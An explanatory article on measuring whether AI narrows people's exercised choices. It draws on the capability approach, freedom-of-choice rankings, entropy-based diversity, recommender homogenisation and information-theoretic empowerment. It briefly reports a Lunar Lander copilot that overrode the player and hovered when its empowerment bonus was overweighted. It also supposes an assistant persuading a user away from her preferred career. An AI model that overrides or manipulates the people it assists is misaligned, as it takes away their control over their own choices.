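# Measuring Whether AI Narrows the Options People Exercise

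## What does it mean for AI to narrow the options people exercise?

Artificial intelligence narrows the options people exercise when people who rely on AI systems end up choosing a smaller variety of things than they otherwise would, such as fewer restaurants, musicians, occupations or ways of phrasing a sentence. Recommender systems rank songs, products and news for each user. Chatbots answer questions about where to eat or what to study. Employers use software to sort job applications, and AI agents now book tables or buy groceries on a person's behalf. Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about the value of having a choice, while computer science and ecology supply many of the measures of variety. In public policy, the United Nations Development Programme built its *Human Development Report 2025* around AI and the choices that people "have and can realize".

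### Options that exist, and options people use

Having an option is different from exercising it. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010), a review of how economists measure freedom of choice, uses the example of Jill, a new graduate who has just chosen teaching as her vocation. Suppose she first talked it over with an AI adviser. Hundreds of occupations exist in her country. Many are closed to her because she lacks the training, cannot afford it, or would be rejected by employers. She has never heard of some of the others. The adviser named eight occupations, and she chose teaching from among them.

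A person's *option set* is everything they could choose in a given situation, whether or not they notice it. Jill's consists of the occupations she could actually enter. The *exercised range* is the variety of options that people take up over a period. For music or lunch, this range is visible in one person's choices over a month. Most people choose a career only a few times, so the range for careers is visible mainly across a cohort of graduates.

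London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, formally define which options are within a person's reach. A person has access to certain bundles of resources, *x*, has personal characteristics *c*, and lives under social conditions *s*. A pattern of use, *f*, turns these into *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*), a list of things the person then does and is. The person's freedom is the set *Q* of every *b* that they could bring about by choosing some *x* and some *f*. At the moment of choosing, they can vary *x* and *f* but cannot change *c* or *s*. For a woman considering engineering, *c* includes her aptitude for mathematics, and *s* includes whether engineering firms hire women. London and Heidari point out that résumé-screening software can alter a job seeker's prospects even if the job seeker never uses it and does not know it exists.

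The same tool can also widen one person's options but not another's. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) borrows an example from the literature on technology. A bicycle greatly extends what its owner can do in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but hardly at all in a desert.

A person also has to notice an option before exercising it, and much of AI's influence falls at this step. London and Heidari count information as a resource, which blurs the distinction between having an option and noticing it a little. On their account, an occupation Jill has no means of learning about may lie outside *Q*, but one she would have found by asking one more question was in her option set all along. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, include noticing in a simulation of online shopping and music listening. Each simulated user is aware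 of a set of items, of which 40 per cent are popular with everyone, 40 per cent are the user's own regular choices and 20 per cent are new to the user. The user picks from this set or, with a fixed probability called the adoption rate, from the recommender's separate list.

People can stop choosing options that are still available because they no longer notice them. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, simulated restaurant recommendations for between 4,000 and 8,000 residents in each of four American metropolitan areas. They kept the residents' real daily schedules and limited suggestions to venues that were within a realistic distance and still had room. Under every algorithm, at least a fifth of the food venues received no visits from the simulated residents, although none had closed. The software learned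 from recent visits, so a venue that nobody had visited lately dropped out of the suggestions, and the weekly retraining accounted for more than half of the loss. Real restaurants that lose their customers eventually close, which reduces the options available as well as the options people notice.

### Fasting and starving

The standard vocabulary for the gap between what people do and what they could do comes from the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen founded. A *functioning* is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished or working as a teacher. A *capability* is the real freedom to achieve a functioning. (The word has nothing to do here with what an AI model can do.)

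Sen's *The Standard of Living* (1985), from the Tanner Lectures on Human Values, contains the best-known illustration. Two people are starving and equally undernourished. One is very poor and has no alternative, while the other has chosen to go without food for religious reasons. Their functionings are the same in terms of nourishment, but only the religious person is fasting, because only that person could have eaten.

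Standard consumer theory does not capture this difference. Sen (1987) explains in *Freedom of Choice* that the theory values a set of options by the one the consumer picks, so a consumer who loses every option except the favourite counts as no worse off. Sen proposes describing a choice together with its alternatives, so that choosing *x* from a set *S* is written *x*/*S*. If *S* shrinks to a smaller set *T*, the person may still pick *x*, but *x*/*T* is a different achievement from *x*/*S*, and the person may not want it. Sen might prefer *The Times* to every other newspaper and yet stop reading it if the government banned the rest.

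This matters for measurement because listening histories, purchase records and employment statistics record the chosen option *x* but seldom the option set *S*. Someone who played only Bach this month may have tried everything and settled on Bach, or may never have come across anything else, and the listening history would look the same either way. If engineering closes to a group of women who were all going to teach anyway, their option sets shrink but the range of options they exercise doesn't change. How much that matters is open to dispute. Sen gives most of the weight to the life a person actually leads, and says only that it is "not absurd" to see some loss when unchosen ways of living disappear.

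### Three ways to compromise a choice

Foster describes three ways Jill's choice of occupation might have been manipulated. Her society might have ruled out most occupations as unsuitable for women, including civil engineering, her preferred one. Foster calls this *agenda manipulation*. A village chieftain might have pressed her into going along with the chieftain's own preferences, which is *preference manipulation*. Or a government official might have chosen for her, which is *choice manipulation*. Foster argues that even if Jill would have become a teacher anyway, the flawed process may change how we should judge the result. Each case has a rough counterpart among AI systems, and none of them requires anyone to intend to manipulate.

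Recommenders act on the agenda, but most of them remove nothing. They move some items to the top and leave the rest where few people will look. How much this matters seems to depend on the size of the catalogue. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) had 348 people pick 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from catalogues of 150. The items were ordered randomly, by ChatGPT for a general audience, or by ChatGPT for the individual. The order made almost no difference to how varied or unusual people's selections were. But a person can look through 150 films. The music data in Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation contain 9,254 artists, and in a catalogue that size people will hardly ever see the low-ranked ones. Software that rejects job applications is closer to Foster's original case because it removes the option.

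A persuasive assistant can change what Jill wants without changing her agenda. Over some weeks of conversation, it might talk her out of engineering while every occupation stays open and visible to her. This is harder to detect than a missing option because her final choice matches her current preferences. It is also harder to condemn because good advice changes minds too. London and Heidari offer one way to distinguish good advice from harmful persuasion. They separate a person's considered values, which make up a life plan, from other preferences the person may act on at a given moment. An assistant that helps Jill see which job fits her plan benefits her. If it encourages a passing enthusiasm that conflicts with the plan, her agency has broken down, even if she is content with the decision.

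An AI agent that chooses on someone's behalf is in a similar position to the functionary. One difference is that people appoint their agents and can dismiss them, whereas Jill had no say over the functionary. In Matz and colleagues' example, the older kind of system recommends a restaurant and the new kind books it. Delegation need not involve manipulation, but it does mean that the software's selection tendencies directly affect what the person eats, reads or watches. In the same experiment where reordering the catalogue had so little effect, a ChatGPT agent that knew nothing about the participants chose far more popular items than the participants chose for themselves.

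All three manipulations concern the process of choosing. Foster distinguishes this process from the opportunity a set of options offers, which depends on the number and quality of the options. Economists have several competing ways to rank sets by the opportunity they offer.

### One person's range and everybody's

To say that a range has narrowed, one has to count options, and a plain count does badly. Someone who eats nine meals in ten at a noodle bar and the tenth at a pizzeria has used two restaurants, but does not have the variety of someone who alternates between them. Shannon entropy takes the shares into account. If a share *p*ᵢ of all choices goes to option *i*, the entropy in bits is

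H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

This is roughly the average number of yes/no questions needed, asking as efficiently as possible, to find out which option a randomly picked choice went to. But entropy is awkward to read as an amount of variety. *Entropy and diversity* (Jost, 2006), written for ecologists, compares a community of eight equally common species with one of sixteen. The second is twice as diverse by any ordinary standard, but the entropies are 3 bits and 4 bits. The paper therefore converts entropy into an *effective number*, 2^H, which is the number of equally used options that would give the same entropy. The two communities then have effective numbers of 8 and 16. The person who alternates between two restaurants has an effective number of 2, and the noodle-bar regular has about 1.4.

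The same calculation works at two levels. *Individual range* is the variety within one person's choices. *Collective range* is the variety across a whole population's choices, calculated by pooling them and treating them as one person's. One can widen while the other narrows.

Suppose a town has four restaurants and four equal groups of diners. Each group eats only at its own restaurant. Then everyone starts using a recommender, which leads every diner to split their visits evenly between the same two restaurants.

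| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one diner's visits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Individual range | 1 | 2 |
| Entropy of the town's visits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Collective range | 4 | 2 |

Individual range has doubled, so each diner can truthfully report more variety, but collective range, the number of restaurants the town uses, has halved. The option sets have not changed, since all four restaurants are still open to everyone.

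The town's collective range fell because its groups became less distinct from one another. Jost calculates collective range by averaging the groups' entropies, converting the average to an effective number, and multiplying that by a factor for how distinct the groups are. The factor runs from 1, when all groups behave identically, to the number of groups, when they have nothing in common. In the town, the effective number rose from 1 to 2 but the factor fell from 4 to 1, so collective range fell from 1 × 4 = 4 to 2 × 1 = 2. When collective range falls because many people rely on the same or similar systems, as it did here, the fall is usually called *homogenisation*.

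Researchers on recommender systems call this combination the diversity paradox. They have found it in real shops as well as in simulations, but it doesn't always occur. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an experiment that gave one group of listeners personalised podcast recommendations and another group the most popular podcasts. Personalisation made each listener's podcasts less varied but increased variety across the group. A study that reports "diversity" without specifying whether it measured individuals or the group could therefore support either conclusion.

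### Compared with what, and is it a loss?

The restaurant example leaves two questions open: compared with what baseline has the range changed, and is the change a loss?

In the example, the baseline was the town before the recommender arrived. Real studies have to choose a baseline, and the choice can reverse the result. Matz and colleagues also tested an agent that had a summary of each participant drawn from that person's ChatGPT history. They scored selections for distinctiveness, meaning how unpopular the chosen items were. This agent's selections were about 0.15 of a standard deviation less distinctive than a random draw from the catalogue, but 0.48 more distinctive than the participants' own choices. A random draw is a poor baseline for most purposes, because people with any tastes at all will score below it.

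The result can also depend on whether users are compared at one point or followed over time. When Barlacchi and colleagues compared simulated users at the end of a run, those who followed recommendations more often could show a greater individual range. When they held the adoption rate fixed and followed users through the run, individual range fell under every recommender and in both datasets. They call the apparent gain illusory, which seems too strong, because heavy adopters could still finish with more variety than light adopters. The adoption rate mostly affected the level at which users started, not how their range declined, so anyone making a simple before-and-after comparison would blame heavy use for a decline that lighter users also experienced. Measuring the system's effect requires a comparison with what the same people would have chosen over the same period without it, which nobody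 observes directly.

Even a perfect baseline would not show whether losing the options mattered. The two abandoned restaurants may have been bad ones that diners kept visiting out of habit, or they may have been the only places in town that served a certain cuisine. The effective numbers are the same either way, so a verdict needs some account of what the options were worth to people, including the ones they gave up. For London and Heidari, an interaction that removes options may be acceptable if the person stays above a minimum level in each basic capability and gets some benefit in return, unless it shuts off a life plan that the person had good reason to pursue.

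## How can the freedom in a set of options be measured?

Economists and philosophers have mostly measured freedom of choice by ranking option sets, without looking at what people then pick. They disagree about whether to rank sets by the number of options, the quality of the best one, the differences among the options, or how easily a person can take them up. To compare these approaches, suppose only four occupations exist and Jill, the graduate from Foster's example, could face either of two option sets, or menus. The mixed menu contains civil engineering and primary teaching. The teaching menu contains primary, secondary and nursery teaching.

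### Counting the options

The simplest method gives the teaching menu more freedom, because three is more than two. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that this crude method follows from three axioms that each look harmless:

1. Any two menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
2. A menu of two options offers strictly more freedom than either option alone.
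3. Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing one they share, does not change how the two compare.

Jill's menus show how the proof works. Engineering alone ties with secondary teaching alone, by axiom 1. Adding primary teaching to both preserves the tie, by axiom 3, so the mixed menu offers exactly as much freedom as primary and secondary teaching together. Secondary and nursery teaching together offer more than secondary teaching alone, by axiom 2. Adding primary teaching to both preserves that ranking, by axiom 3, so the full teaching menu offers more than primary and secondary teaching, and therefore more than the mixed menu. The same steps work for menus of any size. Menus of equal size tie, which can be shown by swapping options one at a time. A larger menu offers more freedom than a smaller one because it contains a menu of the smaller one's size plus at least one more option.

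Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting options a "naive principle". Sen objects that it includes worthless options, as Côté (2021) recounts in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*. Someone who can choose among several interesting lives gains no freedom from the option of being beheaded at dawn, and a car buyer gains none from being offered a second copy of the same car with a defective gearbox. Near-duplicates are a problem even when none is defective. Counting ranks ten ways of walking to work above one way of walking and one of cycling, an example from *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value* (Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs, 2025).

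Foster traced the problem to axiom 1 by weakening the other two. He allowed an extra option to add no freedom, and he kept only the half of axiom 3 that concerns adding options. The rankings that still qualify all count options up to some ceiling and ignore any beyond it. With a ceiling of two, Jill's menus tie. Axiom 1 prevents a ranking from considering what the options are, so it can only count them. Foster thinks this is defensible if we know only that the options exist, but we usually know more.

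The count also depends on how finely someone divides the options. If a careers website lists "teaching" as one occupation, the mixed menu has two options and the other menu has one.

### The best option, and the best option for whom

Suppose Jill ranks engineering first, then primary, secondary and nursery teaching. Under the standard theory that Sen criticised, a menu *A* is worth only as much as its best option. Economists call this value indirect utility:

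U(A) = max *u*(*a*), taken over every option *a* in *A*

Foster scores each option by how many existing options it matches or beats. Engineering scores 4 and primary teaching 3, so the mixed menu scores higher, 4 to 3. Secondary and nursery teaching add nothing to the score because Jill would never pick them.

This deals with the beheading and the gearbox, but it makes the result depend on preferences that the menu itself may have shaped. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, gives the example of Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government closes the medical schools, and Bob comes to prefer farming. The closure took away his best option by his old preferences but not by his new ones. Persuasion by an AI assistant could affect the score in the same way. If it led Jill to put primary teaching first, her best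 option would be in both menus and the two menus would tie.

Foster's alternative, *effective freedom*, allows for uncertainty about what Jill will want. She might have any of several rankings of the options, and she will learn which one before she chooses. One menu offers at least as much effective freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every ranking she might have. It offers strictly more if its best option is also better under at least one of those rankings. On this measure, an option she doesn't choose can still add to her freedom, because she might have turned out to want it.

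This makes the result depend on which rankings are possible. Consider three:

- Engineering-first: engineering, primary, secondary, nursery.
- Primary-first: primary, secondary, nursery, engineering.
- Secondary-first: secondary, primary, nursery, engineering.

If only the engineering-first ranking is possible, effective freedom is the same as indirect utility, and the mixed menu offers more. Adding the primary-first ranking doesn't change this result, because the menus tie under it. But the teaching menu is better under the secondary-first ranking, so if that ranking is also possible, each menu is better under one of the rankings and the method cannot rank them. If every ranking is possible, one menu offers more than another only if it contains every option in the other and at least one more.

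To get a number in every case, Foster counts the options that a menu effectively includes. An option counts if, for each ranking Jill might have, the menu contains something at least as good.

| Rankings Jill might have | Mixed menu | Teaching menu |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering-first only | 4 | 3 |
| Engineering-first or primary-first | 4 | 3 |
| Engineering-first, primary-first or secondary-first | 3 | 3 |
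| Any ranking at all | 2 | 3 |

The top row is indirect utility and the bottom row is Pattanaik and Xu's counting. Both are the same calculation, the first with complete knowledge of Jill's preferences and the second with complete ignorance of them. A company that believed its system had predicted Jill's ranking exactly could therefore remove every option except her favourite and report no loss of freedom. If the prediction were wrong, Jill would lose freedom, but the company's calculation would not show it.

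Someone therefore has to decide which rankings to include. The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed attaching a probability to each ranking and taking the expected value of the best option. With the scoring used above, the mixed menu wins whenever Jill is more likely to be engineering-first than secondary-first. Other economists count only preferences that would be reasonable for a person to hold, which would stop Bob's adapted preference from determining the result. Costella objects that people do not agree on what is reasonable. Deriving the list of rankings from a person's own deeper values avoids that dispute, but the person has to know how the options rank under each value, and an outsider has to find out. Costella's own solution is to use ordinary preferences to judge whether an option helps a person express who they are.

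### Counting kinds of option

Another response to the ten walks is to count kinds of option. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002), in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, start from a list of which pairs of options are similar. They score a menu by the smallest number of groups it can be split into so that all the options in each group are similar to one another. If all three kinds of teaching are similar, the teaching menu forms one group and the mixed menu forms two, so the mixed menu scores higher.

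Two options can each be similar to a third without being similar to each other, though. Primary teaching, for example, might be similar to both nursery and secondary teaching, while nursery and secondary teaching are not similar. The teaching menu then has two groups, so it ties with the mixed menu. It would still have two groups without primary teaching, so including that job adds nothing to the measured freedom. Bossert and colleagues would decide what counts as similar by objective judgment or social norms, not by asking the chooser. For political parties, one could compare their policies on tax, education, the environment and defence.

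A yes-or-no list of similar pairs leaves out how far apart options are, and engineering is surely further from teaching than surveying is. But van Hees (2004) found in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* that these distances are hard to build into a ranking of menus. Each of several proposals for doing this without using preferences led to an impossibility result. One result concerns a natural rule for comparing two menus that share all but one option each, which gives more freedom to the menu whose extra option is further from its nearest neighbour among the shared options. Côté reports that a transitive ranking cannot in general follow this rule when there are four or more options.

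A new example with four occupations shows the problem. In it, primary and secondary teaching are 1 unit apart, as are engineering and surveying. Surveying is 2 units from either kind of teaching, and engineering is 3.

| Menus compared | Distance from the extra option to its nearest shared option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering, primary, secondary *v.* surveying, primary, secondary | Engineering 3, surveying 2 | The menu with engineering wins |
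| Engineering, primary, secondary *v.* engineering, surveying, secondary | Primary 1, surveying 1 | Tie |
| Surveying, primary, secondary *v.* engineering, surveying, secondary | Primary 1, engineering 1 | Tie |

Two menus each tie with the menu of engineering, surveying and secondary teaching, so they should tie with each other, but one beats the other. The rule considers only the nearest neighbour, so it ignores the wide gap between engineering and teaching in the last two comparisons. Counting groups avoids the contradiction because it gives every menu a number, and two menus with the same number as a third must have the same number as each other. Some distance-based scores also give every menu a number, but they have to break some rule that looked reasonable.

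Fayard and colleagues combine variety with value. The compromise in their title is a middle way between caring only about the best option and caring about the whole range. They describe each option by its scores on several dimensions of welfare, such as nourishment and mobility. A menu gets credit for every combination of scores that at least one of its options matches or beats on all dimensions. Writing *A*ᴰ for that region, *v* for how much the person values a combination and *φ* for a weighting function, the menu's score is

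Φ(A) = ∫ *φ*(*v*(*a*)) d*a*, taken over *A*ᴰ

One worked example uses three menus whose options are scored on two dimensions, where *v* is the sum of an option's two scores. The first menu has one option, (10, 3). The second has eight, running from (1, 8) to (8, 1), each with a total of 9. The third has two, (2, 10) and (5, 5).

| Weighting | Single option | Eight options | Two options |
|---|---|---|---|
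| *φ* = *v*² | 1,540 | 1,302 | 1,476 |
| *φ* = *v* | 195 | 204 | 210 |
| *φ* = √*v* | 74.0 | 84.0 | 83.6 |

Each menu comes first under one of the weightings. The paper leaves open how to find out which weighting a person has, so at present whoever runs the calculation can decide which menu wins by choosing the weighting. Both of Jill's menus contain primary teaching, so the comparison would depend on whether engineering adds more to it than the other two teaching jobs do. Squaring the values would favor engineering if it is the outstanding job. The measure is also limited in practice because, with more than two dimensions, the computation required by Fayard and colleagues' exact method doubles with each additional option that no other option beats.

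### Options that are open but hard to take

All these methods treat an option as either available or unavailable. Côté (2020), in *Weakness of will and the measurement of freedom*, argues that availability comes in degrees. Willy and Regina can each spend their evenings on job applications, logic problems or essays, or go out drinking with friends. Both have resolved to work. Regina does what she resolves to do, but Willy nearly always gives in and goes out. They have the same four options, so every method described so far that ignores preferences rates them as equally free, but Côté thinks Willy is less free.

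Côté grades each option between 0 and 1 by its *accessibility*, the chance that a person who intends to take it will succeed. Adding up the grades gives a graded version of counting options. All four of Regina's options are fully accessible, so her total is 4. If Willy has a 0.3 chance of carrying out each of the three kinds of work and is certain to manage the pub, his total is 1.9. Removing an option can raise the total. If Willy loses the pub option because his friends leave town, and nothing else tempts him, his three remaining options might each rise to 1, for a total of 3.

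This suits AI systems that bury options without removing them. If a recommender moves civil engineering from the top of Jill's results to the fortieth page, every ordinary count of her options stays the same, but engineering could become less accessible. Whether it does depends on which intention one tests. If Jill has already decided to be a civil engineer, she will search for it by name, and the ranking will hardly matter. If she instead intends to find the occupation that suits her best, and doesn't know that it is engineering, her position is closer to another case that Côté discusses, in which someone is locked in a room by a padlock and doesn't know the combination. Nothing stops them from entering the right numbers, but the chance that they will is tiny. If burying engineering cuts its accessibility to 0.1 relative to this second intention, the mixed menu's total falls from 2 to 1.1.

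It also matters that the chance is conditional on trying. Côté imagines a mind-reading enemy who blocks whatever you set out to do and otherwise leaves you alone. At any moment hardly anything is blocked, yet you can achieve almost nothing. Hiring software that rejects people like Jill is a milder version. Most people never apply for a given job, so an average over everyone would show few obstructions even if the rejection rate among applicants were very high.

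*Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020), a commentary, points out that the grades must be specific to each person as well as to each option, or Willy and Regina would still get equal scores. The grades can then reflect money and social position as well as willpower. For example, two people might both be able to enter a profession, one comfortably and the other only by working much longer hours. The commentary also notes that adding up grades can make a person with no alternatives count as freer than a person with several poor ones, because one certain option scores 1, while four options with a 0.2 chance each score 0.8 in total. Yet the reason for treating all single-option menus alike was that someone with only one option has no freedom of choice.

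### What actual choices can show

The measures above all require knowing the menu. Records of what people chose are much easier to get, and Gaballo and Savaglio (2013), in *On Revealed Diversity*, use them to build a measure. They treat a person's choice as more diverse the more people chose something else. If three people choose *a* and one chooses *c*, each of the three differs from one of the four people, while the fourth differs from three of the four. The average, 0.375, is one possible score for the group. Shannon entropy belongs to the same family of scores, so the effective number from the previous section, about 1.75 in this example, is also a measure of revealed diversity.

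For Jill's menus, the result depends on who is choosing. Suppose 100 graduates face the mixed menu and split evenly, while another 100 face the teaching menu, where 90 choose primary teaching and five choose each of the other two jobs. The effective numbers are 2 and about 1.5, so the mixed menu scores higher. If the second group's tastes were more varied, it could score lower. The measure also treats every pair of options as equally different, so it counts nursery and primary teaching as being as different as teaching and engineering.

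Gaballo and Savaglio state that the measure is meaningful only if people choose freely from a known set. Free people may all choose the same thing, and an undemocratic society could force people to choose differently from one another. The official who chose for Jill in Foster's example could produce a perfect score by assigning graduates evenly across occupations. Gaballo and Savaglio also assume that one person's choice never takes an option away from anyone else. This is reasonable for religious practice or a reading habit, but not for jobs, where the spread of graduates partly depends on how many posts employers had to fill.

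The table applies the main measures to Jill's two menus, using the figures above, and lists what each one requires.

| Measure | Mixed menu | Teaching menu | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 2 | 3 | The menu, and a rule for telling options apart |
| Indirect utility, engineering-first | 4 | 3 | The menu and the person's ranking of all options |
| Effective freedom, three rankings | 3 | 3 | The menu and every ranking the person might have |
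| Groups of similar options | 2 | 1 | The menu and a judgment of similarity for each pair |
| Accessibility, engineering buried | 1.1 | 3 | For each person and option, the chance of success if they try |
| Revealed diversity | 2 | 1.5 | Many people's choices, and grounds for thinking they chose freely from a known menu |

The value-and-variety score of Fayard and colleagues needs more inputs than these other measures do: welfare scores for every option, the person's valuation of them, and a weighting.

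Records of people's choices do not show what options they had. A cohort made up entirely of primary teachers could have had any set of options that included primary teaching, because the graduates might all have preferred it to the others. Economists can often infer preferences from choices when they know the options, or something about the options when they know the preferences, but they cannot infer both from choices alone.

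A choice shows at most that one option was open to the person who made it. Combining many people's choices gives a longer list of options, but we can treat that list as open to each of them only if we assume they all had the same options. That assumption is weakest where software treats people individually. If ten people in Jill's year became engineers, that shows only that engineering was open to those ten. To find out whether it was open to Jill, someone would have to check the vacancies and entry requirements, look at the search results she saw, or send employers an application like hers.

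## Can a person's influence over the future be measured in bits?

Every measure of a menu starts from a list of options. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which software learns by trial and error, instead ask how much difference a person's actions could make to what happens next. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of this called *empowerment*, which is the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into future states of the world. The agent can be a person, a robot or a bacterium. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open, because it lets them do more later.

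### From actions to bits

The calculation treats the world as a noisy telephone line. The person sends an action *A*, and a later state *S* arrives at the other end. The entropy H(*S*) is the uncertainty about the state before we know what the person did. The conditional entropy H(*S*|*A*) is the average uncertainty left once we know the action. The difference between them is the *mutual information*, which is how much the action tells us about the state:

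I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

This depends on how often the person takes each action. The *channel capacity* is the largest value that any mix of actions could produce, and this is the person's empowerment:

E = max I(A; S), taken over every probability distribution *p*(*a*) over actions

In Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's definition, *A* can be a whole sequence of actions, and *S* is what the agent perceives afterwards, so two outcomes the agent cannot tell apart count as one.

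Suppose a person can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes. The action determines the outcome, so H(*S*|*A*) is zero. H(*S*) is largest when all eight outcomes are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ 8, so the person has 3 bits of empowerment. Extra ways to reach the same outcome add nothing. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a person in a room where a robot controls four doors. One door is too small for the person and two of the others lead to the same place, so opening all four gives no more empowerment than opening two that the person can fit through and that lead to different places.

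The score also depends on how far ahead one looks. On a grid, an agent that can stay put or move one square in four directions can reach 5 squares in one step, which is 2.3 bits. In two steps it can reach 13 squares, or 3.7 bits, because some of its 25 possible sequences of moves end on the same square. From a corner, it can reach only 6 squares in two steps, or 2.6 bits.

Now suppose a person chooses between a morning and an afternoon appointment through an AI assistant. The assistant carries out the instruction correctly 90 per cent of the time and otherwise books the other slot. If the person asks for each slot equally often, H(*S*) is 1 bit. Knowing the instruction still leaves a 10 per cent chance of the wrong slot, and that uncertainty is

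h(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

The person's empowerment is 1 − h(0.1), or about 0.53 bits, and no mix of instructions gives more. An error rate of one in ten removes almost half of the person's influence. Côté's accessibility total, which adds up the chances of success, would fall only from 2 to 1.8.

Mistakes reduce the number of bits less if people can recognise them. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) consider a case in which the 10 per cent of attempts that fail all lead to a separate third outcome, such as no appointment at all. The person's choice then carries 0.9 bits.

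An assistant that always booked the wrong slot would leave the person with a full bit, because someone who knew this could ask for the slot they didn't want. Empowerment can therefore include influence that people don't know they have. In Côté's example, a person who is locked in a room and doesn't know the padlock's combination counts as able to leave, because some sequence of numbers would open it. For the same reason, an occupation on the fortieth page of Jill's search results counts as much as one on the first page, if the horizon is long enough for her to reach that page.

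### What the score leaves open

Someone also has to decide which outcomes count. A person who can paint a wall any of 1,024 shades, and can tell them all apart, has 10 bits, while a person who can enter any of eight occupations has 3. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to maximise their own empowerment in Crafter, a survival video game, and counted only control over the items an agent was carrying. If they had included health, an agent would have earned credit for being able to make itself ill. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a person can have very high empowerment and still be unable to reach any goal they might hold.

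Calculating the score exactly requires knowing how every available sequence of actions would turn out. That is feasible for a small grid but not for Crafter, let alone a career. Ji and colleagues therefore estimate a lower bound from the number of distinguishable skills an agent has learned. Records of past actions and results can help, but Salge and colleagues warn that they are enough only if nothing else caused both the actions and the results. If everyone who applied for engineering jobs already had an engineering degree, we could learn little from their success about what would happen if Jill applied.

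### Potential and actual influence

Empowerment measures what people could do, not what they actually do. The mix of actions that gives the maximum is used only to calculate the score, and nobody has to act that way. The measure can therefore distinguish between Sen's two starving people. The one who is fasting has at least 1 bit of influence over being nourished, while the one who is too poor to eat has none.

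It also means the exercised range can narrow without any change in empowerment. In the earlier restaurant example, the recommender halved the town's collective range, but each diner still had 2 bits of empowerment because all four restaurants stayed open.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use a different quantity, *effective empowerment*. They calculate the mutual information from the person's actual behaviour instead of taking the maximum, then add it up over time, giving later moments less weight. At any moment, effective empowerment can equal but not exceed potential empowerment.

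If both restaurants are reliably open, the diner who eats nine meals in ten at a noodle bar and the tenth at a pizzeria has 1 bit of potential empowerment but only 0.47 bits of effective empowerment for each choice of meal. The second figure is the entropy of the visits, which corresponds to the effective number of 1.4 calculated earlier. So when the results of actions are certain, effective empowerment is individual range on a different scale, and it has the same weakness. A diner who always goes to the noodle bar scores zero, whatever the reason, while one who chooses by tossing a coin scores the full bit.

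Researchers sometimes conflate the two quantities, but maximising them can also require opposite behaviour. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) compares them using a hiker on a mountain with many trails down from the summit. The hiker maximises potential empowerment by climbing to the summit, where every trail is available, and staying there, but maximises effective empowerment by repeatedly setting off down different trails.

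### Assistants trained to empower people

Empowerment appeals to designers of AI assistants because an assistant can try to increase it without working out what the person wants. Du and colleagues tested this on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in the middle. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see which square the person was trying to reach. When it acted to increase the person's empowerment, the person reached the goal in all 100 trials.

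A rival assistant inferred the goal from the person's movements. When it considered only two squares and one was the goal, it also succeeded every time and was faster, averaging 2.6 steps against 4.8. But its success rate fell to 55 per cent when neither square was the goal, and to 50 per cent when it considered every square. It sometimes put a block on the goal by mistake, and the person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new clue.

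Du and colleagues also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls but could not see the flags. People landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with one that also received a bonus for empowerment. The bonus used a crude proxy for empowerment: how widely the craft's final positions varied when the software simulated random actions. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which kept many positions reachable but prevented landing. Players rated their control over the lander at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions asked, so the evidence that the bonus improved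 landing is stronger than the evidence that it made players feel more in control.

The substitute worked badly in more complicated settings. Myers and colleagues trained an assistant on effective empowerment and tested it in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained by imitation played the human cook. The table gives average scores in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring what the cook wants | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
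|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one kitchen, the assistant trained on effective empowerment learned to wait until the human cook put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full. It followed the human's lead instead of finishing the quickest dish. Myers and colleagues did not test it with real people. They also proved that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on how well people do on average. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, which real goals are not. As an example of the danger, they note that having a child limits where a family can go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having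 children for that reason.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. When the next few lines are routine and easy to predict, typing them gives the programmer little influence over how the program turns out. The researchers therefore trained the assistant to complete predictable code and to stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. They used a language model to estimate how probable each continuation was, and trained the assistant on the longest one whose probability stayed above a fixed threshold.

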